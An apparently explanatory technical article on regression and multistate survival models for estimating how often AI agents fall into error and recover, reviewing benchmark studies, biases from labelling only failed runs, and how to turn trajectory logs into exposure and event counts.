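# Regression models for how often AI agents make errors and recover from them, across models, scaffolds and tasks

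## Error and recovery rates as a description of an agent

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it take actions such as looking up records, editing files, running programs and clicking through websites. This software, called the scaffold or harness, builds the text the model reads, gives the model tools and turns its outputs into actions. The same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another, which is why Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the harness and the model together as what is being tested.

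Each attempt at a task is a run, and the record of what the agent did in it is a trajectory, which consists of steps. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, defines a step as one agent turn with one piece of reasoning and one action, though the amount in a turn varies between scaffolds. Evaluators usually look only at how the run ended. For a flight-booking agent, they check whether a reservation exists in the database, regardless of what the agent says in its last message. They then report the pass rate, the share of runs that succeed.

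An agent's pass rate does not distinguish a successful run without errors from one in which the agent made three errors and corrected them all. A fuller description gives the rate at which the agent makes errors and the rate at which it recovers from them. Regression models let those two rates depend on the AI model, the scaffold and the task. The methods come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until events such as relapse or death.

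### Four states

At any moment a run is in one of four states: on track, in error, succeeded or failed. A run is on track if it has no uncorrected errors and in error if it has at least one. Once a run has succeeded or failed, it stays in that state. A recovery is a move from in error back to on track through the agent's own actions.

Researchers use the word "error" in two ways. *Failure as a Process* uses it to mean a problematic step, which is an event. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) follows the older usage of dependable computing, where an error is a deviation in the system's state and a failure occurs when the system does not deliver what it was supposed to. The four states require this second meaning, because a wrong payment takes one step to make, but the run remains in error until someone reverses the payment.

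*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the difference between noticing an error and recovering from it. An agent searching for a flight selects the browser's address bar at step 3 instead of the departure field. It types "SEA" there at step 4, notices the problem at step 5 and reopens the airline's site at step 8. The error begins at step 3, and the recovery comes at step 8 because noticing the error at step 5 did not remove it.

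This scheme closely resembles the reversible illness-death model from medical statistics. *An Overview and Recent Developments in the Analysis of Multistate Processes* (Gorfine, Cook and colleagues, 2025) describes that model, in which patients move back and forth between having symptoms and not having them, and may die in either state. The agent version adds success as a second final state and removes the direct transition from on track to failed, on the assumption that a run contains an uncorrected error before it fails.

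### Probabilities per step and intensities

When time is counted in steps, the natural quantity is the transition probability, which is the chance that a run in one state will be in a different state at the next step. At each step, an on-track run finishes successfully with probability s and falls into error with probability q. A run in error recovers with probability r and fails with probability b. Otherwise, the run stays in its current state.

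For time that runs continuously, in minutes or in tokens of text, statisticians use the transition intensity. Take the probability that a run in state k will be in state l after a short interval Δt, given its history so far, divide it by Δt, and let Δt shrink towards zero:

λ(k→l) = lim (1/Δt) · Pr(state l at t + Δt | state k at t, history)

The result is a rate per unit of time, so unlike a probability, it can exceed 1. In a Markov model, this rate depends on the present state but not on the history before it.

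If a state has a single exit with constant rate λ, the chance of leaving it within one unit of time is 1 − e^(−λ). For λ = 0.05 that is 0.049, and for λ = 1 it is only 0.63. Health economists often use this formula to convert rates to probabilities. *A Procedure for Deriving Formulas to Convert Transition Rates to Probabilities* (Jones, Epstein and García-Mochón, 2017) shows that the formula is wrong whenever a state has more than one exit, and wrong for most models in which two events can occur within one period. The correct conversion uses the exponential of the matrix containing all the rates.

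Both complications apply to an agent in error, which can fail instead of recovering, or recover and then err again within the period. Suppose the intensities per step are s = 0.05, q = 0.0625, r = 0.20 and b = 0.05. A run in error then has a 0.167 probability of being on track one step later. The simple formula gives 0.181, and reading the recovery intensity r as a probability gives 0.20. If q is instead 0.025 and r is 0.05, the exact probability is 0.046, which is closer to r. The probability and the intensity nearly agree when transitions within a single step are unlikely.

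### The eventual pass rate

Let P be the probability that a run now on track will eventually succeed. Steps on which nothing changes do not affect P, so only the next move matters. That move is success with probability s/(s+q) and an error with probability q/(s+q). From the error state the run gets back on track with probability ρ = r/(r+b), and its prospects are then P again. Hence

P = s/(s+q) + [q/(s+q)] · ρP,

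and solving for P gives

P = s / (s + q(1−ρ)).

Errors affect the pass rate only through q(1−ρ), the rate at which an on-track agent makes errors it will never undo. Halving the error rate therefore raises the pass rate exactly as much as halving the share of errors the agent fails to recover from. The formula depends only on ratios of the four quantities, so it is the same whether they are probabilities or intensities.

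With no recovery, ρ is zero and P falls to s/(s+q). *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed an early model of agent reliability that is close to this case. In the model, an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task, so doubling the task's length squares the probability of success. Ord took the model's fit as a sign that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

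The derivation depends on three assumptions, none of which holds exactly: the run has no step limit, no run succeeds from the error state, and the rates are constant.

Nearly every evaluation limits the number of steps, and the limit can greatly affect the pass rate. On *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of tasks perfectly within 100 steps and 76.5% within 200. The effect also varies by model. In *CLASHarness* (2026), which covers computer use by several agents at once, raising the limit from 20 to 40 steps added 1.8 percentage points to the pass rate of Claude Opus 5 and 10.0 points to that of Gemini 3.5 Flash. The limit can even change the ranking of agents, as it did in *SceneActBench* (2026). So P is the value that a pass rate approaches as the step limit grows, and a published pass rate may be well below it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable*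 (2026), which also treats an agent's run as a chain of states ending in success or failure, defines P and the pass rate under a step limit separately. Its intermediate states are clusters of similar steps, such as planning or reading a tool's result, so they do not directly show whether an error is present.

Runs sometimes succeed from the error state. Among runs with errors in which Duan and colleagues saw no recovery, 20.6% still completed the task. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) restarted agents from just after an error. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, the error was still there at the end of 40 of the 84 successful continuations, and in some of them a duplicate payment remained. Either the error did not matter to the task or the grader could not detect it. The model can include such runs by allowing a direct move from error to success with probability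 u. If σ = u/(r+b+u) is the chance that an error ends in this move, and ρ becomes r/(r+b+u), the pass rate is (s + qσ)/(s + q(1−ρ)).

Constant rates are the hardest of the three to defend. In the desktop tasks that Duan and colleagues annotated, half of all recoveries took two steps or fewer, but the longest took 78. A single constant recovery rate with that median would practically never produce a 78-step recovery. Either agents become less likely to recover the longer an error has lasted, or some errors were harder to recover from than others from the start, and both would produce the same long tail.

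Studies of whole-task failure have run into a similar ambiguity. Later analyses of success against task length seemed to show that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on, and Ord revised his view in 2026. But Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such a curve cannot show whether the risk falls within a task. If each task has a constant risk but some tasks are riskier than others, runs of the riskier tasks tend to fail early, so the average risk among the remaining runs falls even though no task's risk has changed. Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information. Zhao used such runs in data from the evaluation organisation METR and found no clear support for a falling risk in any model. For five frontier models in one of the two data releases, the runs were evidence against it, under assumptions that the data cannot test. Zhao's risk is per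 minute of human time and is neither q nor r, but estimates of those rates that pool unlike tasks have the same problem.

### Two agents with the same pass rate

The formula has many solutions for each value of P. The two agents below are hypothetical examples, with all four transitions given as probabilities per step.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success from on track, s | 0.05 | 0.05 |
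| Error from on track, q | 0.025 | 0.0625 |
| Recovery from error, r | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Failure from error, b | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Share of errors recovered, ρ | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Eventual pass rate | 80% | 80% |
| Runs with at least one error | 33% | 56% |
| Average number of errors per run | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Average length of an error, in steps | 10 | 4 |

Agent B errs 2.5 times as often per on-track step and recovers four times as often per step in error. For both agents, q(1−ρ) is 0.0125, so both pass 80% of the time. Since s and b are equal, every step ends the run with probability 0.05, whether the agent is on track or in error, and both agents average 20 steps. The two are therefore almost impossible to tell apart from outcomes and step counts alone.

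Real agents can also be good at a task but poor at recovering from faults. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open-weight models with and without an injected fault. The models succeeded in 83.5% of the runs without a fault, but only 46.7% of those successful runs also succeeded when repeated with a fault.

The difference between A and B matters once a user changes how the agents are run. Suppose the user adds a perfect alarm that stops the run at the first error and calls a person. The alarm interrupts a third of A's runs and 56% of B's. Without it, 40% of A's interrupted runs and 64% of B's would have passed. Most of B's interruptions therefore don't add completed tasks, though they may still be worthwhile if an error does damage before the agent undoes it.

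If the detector adds 0.10 to the recovery probability at every step in error, instead of stopping the agent, A's pass rate rises from 80% to 88.9%. B's rises only to 84.8%, because B was already recovering from most of its errors. A check that prevents half of all errors raises both agents' pass rates to 88.9%.

Detecting an error may not, on its own, change r much. Dokme and colleagues gave agents different amounts of help with the same errors. On BFCL, a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, telling agents that something had gone wrong, or where the error was, made little difference. Among errors with a known fix, however, guidance on how to repair the error raised the number of runs that corrected it from 10 to 70 out of 228.

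A tight step limit lowers B's pass rate slightly more than A's, because more of B's successes come after a detour and the limit ends some of those runs before they finish. A passes 55.2% of the time within 20 steps and B 52.7%; within 10 steps, A passes 36.6% of the time and B 34.3%. The gap never exceeds about 2.6 percentage points, which is too small to detect reliably with a few hundred runs. For the limit to have larger effects, like those in *CLASHarness*, the agents must also differ in other ways, such as how quickly they finish when nothing goes wrong.

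### Survival over a long run

Some agents, such as one that manages a simulated business for months, have no natural finishing point, so what matters is how long they run without irreversible failure. Wang and colleagues model this in an appendix using three states (clean, contaminated and failed). Each row of the transition matrix gives the probabilities of moving from one state to each of the three in a single step.

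| From | To clean | To contaminated | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This is the four-state model with success removed. With q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, raising r from 0 to 0.25 increases the probability of surviving 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6, and the probability of being clean at step 100 from about 0.05 to about 0.6. Wang and colleagues label these figures as computed illustrations. They chose the parameters instead of estimating them from any agent's trajectories.

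At r = 0.25 an agent recovers from five errors in six, so q(1−ρ), the share of clean steps on which it makes an error it will never undo, is about 0.005. The probability of taking 100 clean steps without such an error is then 0.995 to the power of 100, or about 0.61.

Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival in their model depends mainly on the recovery rate. That is true while q stays at 0.03. If q falls to 0.005 and the agent never recovers, survival at 100 steps is about 0.67, slightly higher than with the large increase in r. The algebra therefore gives no reason to prefer better recovery to fewer errors. A developer choosing between them needs to know the two rates for actual agents and how much each varies with the model, scaffold and task.

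## What recorded trajectories show about errors and recoveries

Estimating how often an agent errs and recovers requires data on both successful and failed runs, including the step where each error began and the step, if any, where the agent corrected it. Few published datasets contain all of this. ReInBench, which Duan and colleagues built for their October 2026 study of when to intervene, comes closest. It contains 1,259 runs and 1,403 errors, and the agents recovered from 725 of the errors.

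### Errors and recoveries in desktop and web tasks

Duan and colleagues labelled runs that others had already published. Most come from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in browsers and desktop applications, where the agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5. In the other 273 runs, GPT-5 performed web tasks in the SeeAct scaffold. These models came out between February 2025 and January 2026, and newer ones have since replaced all of them.

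Two language models labelled each run independently, and three researchers then checked every label. Each error came with a condition that would show it was gone, such as the right text being in the right field. Recovery happened at the first step where the run met that condition. If the error came back after that, it counted as a new error.

| OSWorld tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.5 |
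|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 304 | 339 | 343 |
| Errors | 588 | 343 | 271 |
| Errors recovered | 268 | 226 | 165 |
| Errors per run | 1.93 | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Share of errors recovered | 45.6% | 65.9% | 60.9% |
| Unrecovered errors per run | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Kimi K2.5 made the fewest errors per run, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from the largest share of its errors. The two agents ended up with nearly the same number of unrecovered errors. The evidence is stronger for the difference in errors per run than for the difference in recovery share. If errors are independent of each other, the first gap is about three standard errors and the second is only 1.3.

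Some of these differences may come from the tasks. On tasks where all three agents made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 52.7% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%. This comparison holds the tasks fixed, but some agents' errors may still have been harder to recover from than others'. The agents also often did well on different tasks. Among shared tasks where at least one agent recovered from all its errors, just one agent did so on 52.9%, and all three did so on only 7.8%.

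Errors per run also differ from the error rate q, because an agent that takes more steps has more chances to err. The quality checks removed 56 of the 360 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 13 of the 356 by Kimi K2.5, which could bias the comparison if the removed runs were unusual.

The data company Snorkel AI also found that models with similar error rates can recover at different rates in coding tasks. In its *Coding agents don’t need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026), Qwen 3 Coder and Nemotron 3 Nano each made about three errors per task, but Qwen recovered from 83.5% of them and Nemotron from 70.2%. Recovery varied far more by type of error, from 16% for failures to find a network address to 100% for some software installation problems. This is weak evidence on its own because it is a company's own analysis and a language model classified the errors.

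All three agents had a median recovery time of two steps on desktop tasks. On web tasks the median was three steps, and the slowest recovery took 48. These figures exclude errors that agents never corrected. The desktop agents recovered from only 54.8% of their errors, so they had corrected half of all errors only after about 91% of the eventual recoveries, well into the long tail of recovery times. A recovery rate calculated from the two-step median would be much too high, because it ignores the time agents spent in errors they never fixed.

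An experiment by Duan and colleagues suggests that the long tail arises at least partly because some errors are harder to fix from the start. They trained a system to predict whether an agent would recover, using only the task's goal and up to five steps ending with the error. For the three desktop agents, it scored 73% to 74% on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights both outcomes equally, compared with about 50% for guessing. Errors may also become harder to fix over time.

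A Markov model assumes that an agent's earlier recoveries don't affect its chance of recovering now. In ReInBench, agents that had already recovered from an error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. But the types of error an agent has already recovered from are also likely to be easier, and this alone could produce the gap.

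Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% of runs where they recovered from some, and 20.6% of runs where they recovered from none. The runs that failed after a full recovery are hard to explain with the four-state model, which has no direct move from on track to failed. Some may have reached a step limit, and others may contain an error that was not labeled.

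### Errors in successful runs

Unlike ReInBench, *Failure as a Process*, published in July 2026, tests every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. It covers seven models, three scaffolds and 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, with 1,794 usable runs, 610 of them successful.

The models, which include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, perform well below current ones. The 21 combinations of model and scaffold passed between 19% and 45% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Fable have since reached about 83% on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, which uses a later version of the benchmark. Terminal-Bench's maintainers now describe many of its tasks as saturated.

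Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two human annotators reviewed each failed run and settled the final ones. They marked three points in every failed run:

- the decisive error, which eventually led to the failure (median step 7);
- the lock-in, after which the annotators saw no correct attempt at recovery (median step 12);
- the first visible sign of the error (around step 16).

The median failed run lasted 27 steps. Within a run, the median gap between the decisive error and the lock-in was one step, but in 239 runs it was more than ten. These gaps are not recovery times, because by definition the agent never corrects a decisive error.

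Of the successful runs, 71% contained at least one error that the agent overcame. These recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while unsuccessful recovery attempts in failed runs lasted a median of 12. Visible signs of error were about equally common in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones.

About 433 successful runs contained an error. If all 1,184 failed runs did too, agents succeeded in 27% of the runs in which they erred, but the share of individual errors from which they recovered, ρ, could be much higher. In the constant-rate model, the share of successful runs that contain a recovery is ρ·q/(s+q), and here that share is 0.71. Runs that succeeded without any error make up about 10% of the total, so q/(s+q) is about 0.90 and ρ is about 0.71/0.90, or 0.79. An average run would then contain about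 three errors, and a single unrecovered error would make it fail. This is only an illustration, because it treats 21 agents and 89 unlike tasks as if they all had the same rates.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) measure recovery per run in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, so the distinction matters when reading their results. They studied 2,518 runs and released 1,423 of them as a benchmark called TRAVERSE. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run. If the agent made a mistake and still solved the task, the run counts as a recovery.

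By this measure, agents recovered in 30.5% of runs overall, 72% on software engineering tasks and 19% on command-line tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from failing tests, which in software engineering often expose errors that the agent has overlooked. They call their recovery findings directional because the samples are smaller than those behind their other results.

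Rahman and colleagues found mistakes in 23% of the successful Terminal-Bench runs they studied, compared with 71% in *Failure as a Process*. The two studies share several models and scaffolds and took many of their runs from the same public collection, CodeTracer, so differences between the agents are unlikely to explain the gap. The rates probably differ because the studies define mistakes differently. Rahman and colleagues count a step as a mistake only if it changes something, was wrong given what the agent knew, and led away from a solution, while *Failure as a Process* counts any observable mistake. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rule used to code the logs.

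Rahman and colleagues also report how often one wrong step follows another. After a correct step, the next was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% on command-line tasks. After a wrong step, these figures rose to 40.4% and 58.1%. They describe whether individual steps are wrong, and a run can remain in error through many correct steps. In one run from *Failure as a Process*, an agent failed to enter the right directory at step 2 and then built an entire website in the wrong place, with no sign of trouble until step 23. About 84% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues examined ended on a step labelled correct. Treating these figures as transition probabilities would therefore greatly overstate the recovery probability, r. In software engineering, it would give q equal to 0.030 and r equal to 1 − 0.404, or about 0.60.

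In about 43% of failed runs, the annotators found no single mistake that caused the failure. The four-state model is hard to apply to these runs because it needs a step at which the error began.

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran three models from 2025 in two scaffolds on 465 research questions, giving 2,790 runs. It found errors in 97.3% of failed runs and 36.9% of successful ones. It labelled only errors that affected the path to the answer and did not count recovered mistakes, so its data can show how often each combination of model and scaffold makes harmful errors, but not how often it corrects them. In most of the successful runs with errors, an error presumably stayed in place and the answer was right anyway.

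### Bias from labelling only failed runs

Many datasets contain only failures. Wang, Wen and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs from several multi-agent systems. Claude read each run and identified the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. In 34 runs the agents responded to the error, for example by replanning or retrying, but they never fully removed it.

The method selects faults that lasted to the end, so its labels leave out errors that the agents recovered from. In 88 of the runs, a person had also marked a decisive error. Claude placed the origin of the failure later than the person did in 11 of these, in most cases because the agents had repaired the error that the person marked.

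Some failures had causes other than agent error. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched all 58 published failures of one system and found that a content filter had crashed 26 of the runs. In 25 of those runs, the scaffold then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

*CUADebug* (2026) also covers only failed runs, mostly those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on OSWorld. Its annotators traced 53.9% of the failures to reasoning and control rather than to misreading the screen or clicking in the wrong place. Such data can show where failures begin and what causes them, but without successful runs they cannot give an agent's overall error or recovery rate, even if annotators label every error.

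The hypothetical agents A and B from the previous section show how large the bias can be. The table compares their true values with the estimates an analyst would get from unlimited, perfectly labelled failures.

| | A, all runs | A, failed runs | B, all runs | B, failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per run | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Error probability per on-track step, q | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.0625 | 0.1125 |
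| Share of errors recovered, ρ | 50% | 17% | 80% | 44% |
| Recovery probability per step in error, r | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.20 | 0.111 |

In a failed run, every on-track stretch ends in an error, because the stretches that end in success are all in the excluded runs. The analyst therefore estimates s + q instead of q. Every failed run also contains one error that the agent never fixed, which lowers the estimate of r to r·q/(s+q).

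Because of this bias, a regression on failed runs alone would give the wrong rate ratios as well as the wrong rates. B would appear to err 1.5 times as often as A per on-track step, when the true ratio is 2.5, and to recover 6.7 times as often per step in error, when the true ratio is 4.

In ReInBench, agents recovered from an average of 71.9% of their errors in successful runs and 37.8% in unsuccessful ones. Snorkel AI also reported a higher share for successful runs (95.0%) than for unsuccessful ones (73.5%).

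An analyst who knows the pass rate P can correct for the bias if the rates are constant. If x is the share of errors recovered within failed runs, then q/(s+q) = x + (1−P)(1−x), and dividing x by this gives ρ. For agent A, x is 0.167 and P is 0.8, so q/(s+q) is 0.333 and ρ is 0.5, the correct value. The correction is fragile with real data because failed runs come disproportionately from hard tasks, where the rates are likely to differ. Labelling some successful runs as well is safer.

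### Restarting agents from an error

Since recoveries are hard to find in ordinary logs, some researchers start agents in an error state and test whether they recover. In an early version of this test, described in *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), Letta, a company that builds agents, had gpt-4o-mini attempt Terminal-Bench tasks, kept the failed runs, and asked stronger models to continue from where each had ended.

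The models averaged 11.2%, compared with 26.3% from a fresh start. Some of that drop may come from the choice of tasks, because those that gpt-4o-mini failed are probably harder than average. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from first to third in the ranking, while GPT-5, which had scored only 20.2% from a fresh start, came first. *Recovery-Bench*, the paper on the benchmark, also singles out GPT-5's improvement in its abstract.

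In Letta's design, every model gets the same errors to fix, unlike in ordinary logs. But a much weaker model made those errors, and a model may find its own errors harder to notice. Models did worst when they received the full record of the failed attempt and best when they received only the files it had left behind, so the record of an error can make recovery harder.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, tested newer agents on their own errors. They took 619 failed runs of long desktop tasks by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi-K3 and three open-weight models, and located the error that caused each failure. Human experts repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes. The same agent then resumed the run, between 0 and 25 steps after the error, without being told that anything was wrong.

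Agents had three attempts from each starting point, with up to 100 further steps per attempt. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 25.5% of tasks in at least one attempt at its most successful starting depth. Claude Opus 4.8 did not exceed 7.7% at any depth. The same two agents completed 85.0% and 68.9% of tasks from a clean start in the benchmark that Hu and colleagues built on, but the new tasks are longer and typically chain three of the old ones together.

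These results describe recovery only from errors that the agent had already failed to correct once, so they are not estimates of r. The agent's recovery rate across all errors must be higher, because the test excluded any error it corrected on the first attempt.

The same selection complicates comparisons between agents. Hu and colleagues trained a small model on examples of recovery and restarted it from Kimi-K3's errors. Starting immediately after the error, the small model completed 16.6% of the tasks and Kimi-K3 completed 11.6%. But the test included only errors that Kimi-K3 had already failed to fix, and these weren't chosen for being hard for the small model. Even if the two models were equally good at recovering, the small one would probably have completed more tasks.

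The benchmark also varies the number of steps since the error, which helps show whether errors get harder to fix with time. GPT-5.5's success rate showed no clear decline. It was 20.1% immediately after the error, 25.5% after 20 steps and 18.9% after 25. The success rate of EvoCUA-32B, an open-weight model, fell from 6.4% to 2.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the number of test cases falls from 602 to 231 as the delay grows, so the older errors come from a different mix of runs.

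Attempts in which the agent recognised that something was wrong succeeded only slightly more often than the rest, at 15.6% against 12.2% when averaged over the six agents. Rahman and colleagues likewise found a difference of at most two percentage points within software engineering and within command-line tasks. Both results agree with the earlier finding that telling agents about an error helps little unless they also learn how to repair it.

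### Recovery by scaffold

None of these studies reports a recovery rate for each scaffold. *Failure as a Process* comes closest, reporting pass rates and causes of failure for all 21 combinations. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 19% of the tasks in MiniSWE (a minimal scaffold), 30% in OpenHands (which offers more tools) and 40% in Terminus2 (which works through a terminal session). Kimi K2 passed between 31% and 33% in all three. The scaffold's effect on pass rates can therefore vary widely between models.

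The published tables do not show whether Terminus2 prevented Gemini's errors or helped it correct them. The causes of failure do not show this either, because misusing available information, as opposed to lacking knowledge or skill, accounted for between 57% and 62% of Gemini's failures in every scaffold.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on the task and its feedback, not on the scaffold. They saw the same general pattern in four scaffolds, but the scaffolds ran on different tasks. SWE-agent and OpenHands ran only on software engineering tasks, and Terminus 2 ran only on command-line tasks. Differences between scaffolds could therefore come from either the task or the scaffold, so the comparison cannot rule out that scaffolds affect recovery.

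The public dataset that comes with *Failure as a Process* has the runs needed for a better comparison, because each model attempts the same tasks in each scaffold. Researchers would still have to label every error in the failed runs, including those the agent corrected before making the decisive one. But the dataset has only one run for each combination of model, scaffold and task, and ReInBench has only one for each model and task. Without repeated runs, researchers can't tell from either dataset how much of the variation in recovery comes from the task and how much from chance.

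## Turning trajectory logs into exposure and event counts

A transition rate is the number of events divided by the exposure, which is the amount of time or work during which those events could have happened. To get both numbers from a trajectory log, an analyst writes rules for when an error begins and ends, labels the runs, makes one row per step, attaches the covariates (recorded features that the rate may depend on) and adds up the rows.

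### Rules for when an error begins and ends

Awkward cases need rules before labelling starts, because each choice changes the counts. Duan and colleagues write a condition for each error and date the recovery from when it is met. They treat repeated failed fixes as part of the same error, so if an agent tries three fixes and only the third works, that counts as one error and one recovery. They also count a valid alternative route as a recovery, even if the agent never repairs the original mistake.

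An agent can recover without noticing that anything was wrong. For example, an agent that already knows which of two products meets the user's budget may keep switching between their pages, then recover by picking the right one without ever mentioning the loop. In ReInBench, 172 of the 725 recoveries came without any visible sign that the agent had recognised the error, so a rule that requires such a sign would miss almost a quarter of them.

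Duan and colleagues could measure the time from error to recovery for only 600 of the 659 recovered errors on the desktop tasks. Dropping the other 59 would make recovery look rarer than it was, so it is better to record the earliest and latest step at which each recovery could have happened. When an error is discovered late and annotators can only give a range of steps for its start, the analysis needs methods for interval-censored data. If the labels are noisy, it also needs to model labelling mistakes, because one wrong label can create both an error and a recovery that never happened.

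### One row per step

Each row gives the state at the start of a step and any transition during that step. In the constructed example run below, the agent errs during step 5, recovers during step 8 and succeeds at step 12.

| Step | State at start | Transition during step | Earlier steps in this state | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On track | None | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | On track | None | 1 | 2 |
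| 3 | On track | None | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | On track | None | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | On track | Error | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | In error | None | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | In error | None | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | In error | Recovery | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | On track | None | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | On track | None | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | On track | None | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | On track | Success | 3 | 0 |

Nine steps start on track, and they contain one error and one success. Three steps start in error, and they contain one recovery. This run alone would give estimates of 1/9 for both q and s, and 1/3 for r.

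Step 5 counts as on-track exposure because the run was on track when the step began. Counting it in the error state instead would leave eight steps on track and four in error, which raises q to 1/8 and lowers r to 1/4. The layout misses any error that the agent makes and fixes within a single step, so a scaffold with long steps may seem to make fewer errors than it does.

Survival software often requires the same information in a different format. *Reduction Techniques for Survival Analysis* (Piller, Orsini and colleagues, 2025) describes a start–stop format with one row for each stay in a state. In this format, the example run has three rows: on track from 0 to 5, in error from 5 to 8, and on track from 8 to 12. An episode number distinguishes repeat visits to a state. If a covariate changes during a stay, the analyst splits the row at that point.

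Many programs also need a separate row for every transition that could have happened, a layout that *The R package ebmstate for disease progression analysis* (2022) calls long format. An on-track run can err or succeed, and a run in error can recover or fail, so the 12 step rows become 24, three of which contain an event. Each step counts as exposure for two transitions (the nine on-track steps count for both errors and successes), so adding up exposure over the whole file would give 24 steps for a 12-step run. Gorfine and colleagues list the R package mstate among the tools that prepare such data.

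The last step is to sum the rows that share the same covariates, which gives an exposure and a set of event counts for each group. These totals are enough to fit a regression that assumes a constant rate within each group, but not to check that assumption. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends dividing the runs into segments before pooling their counts if the data do not fit a single chain. The original rows are therefore worth keeping, with run and task identifiers.

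### Overlapping errors, relapses and crashes

A run with two uncorrected errors stays in the error state until the agent has fixed both. Suppose the agent makes one error in step 5 and fixes it in step 10, and makes another in step 7 and fixes it in step 8. The run is in the error state for steps 6 to 10 and recovers once, a rate of 0.20 per step. If exposure is counted separately for each error, there are two recoveries in six error-steps, a rate of 0.33 per error-step.

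The rate of 0.20 is the right one for the four-state model, because it measures how soon the run gets back on track. A study of how quickly agents fix individual errors would use 0.33. Both rates can be calculated from a list of errors that records when each one starts and ends. The second error does not count towards q, which covers only errors made from the on-track state, but the number of open errors can be a covariate for recovery.

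A relapse after a confirmed recovery counts as a new error, as in ReInBench. If the recovery condition is too easy to meet, one long error will look like a series of short ones, and both q and r will be too high.

Crashes are common enough to need their own event code. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025) ran 21,730 agent attempts and used language models to search some of the logs for problems. On three benchmarks, agents encountered at least one barrier in the environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks.

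If something unrelated to the agent causes a crash, such as a server outage, the rows stop there with no final transition, which statisticians call censoring. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* treats such runs this way, keeping the transitions up to the crash. But the agent causes some crashes, and the log-reading instructions that Kapoor and colleagues used include repeated tool failures that crash the browser. A bug in the scaffold is also part of the agent's performance if users would run the same scaffold. Recording crashes under a separate code lets an analyst treat them first as censoring and then as failures, and check whether the conclusions change.

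Step limits also cut runs short, and they need their own correction because evaluation software may still score the run. The score is nearly always "incorrect", according to *Setting Limits*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to its Inspect software.

### Choosing a clock

Exposure can be measured in steps, tool calls, tokens or time, and the choice can reverse a comparison. Suppose scaffolds X and Y each spend 100 steps in error. X makes three tool calls per step and recovers 30 times, while Y makes one call per step and recovers 12 times. X has the higher recovery rate per step, at 0.30 compared with 0.12 for Y. But X made 300 calls in error and Y made 100, so Y has the higher rate per call, at 0.12 compared with 0.10 for X.

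In the constant-rate model, the eventual pass rate P depends only on the ratios of s to q and of r to b, so the choice of clock does not affect it. The choice does affect comparisons of speed, including the rate ratios in a regression. For example, X's recovery rate is 2.5 times Y's per step but 0.83 times Y's per call.

| Clock | Question it suits |
|---|---|
| Steps | How many turns should a monitor wait before stepping in? |
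| Tool calls | How many actions does the agent take before it corrects an error? |
| Output tokens | How much text must the model generate to recover? |
| Wall-clock time | How long does a fault last for the user? |
| Working time | How fast does the agent recover when nothing holds it up? |

Steps are a good default within one scaffold, but comparing them across scaffolds requires care. UK AISI defines a turn as one call to the model and distinguishes it from a message, because one turn often produces several messages. Logs may mix the two. In the Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF), a shared log format, "steps" include user and system messages as well as the agent's turns. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* lists OpenHands, Claude Code and Codex among the agents whose runs this evaluation framework can save in ATIF.

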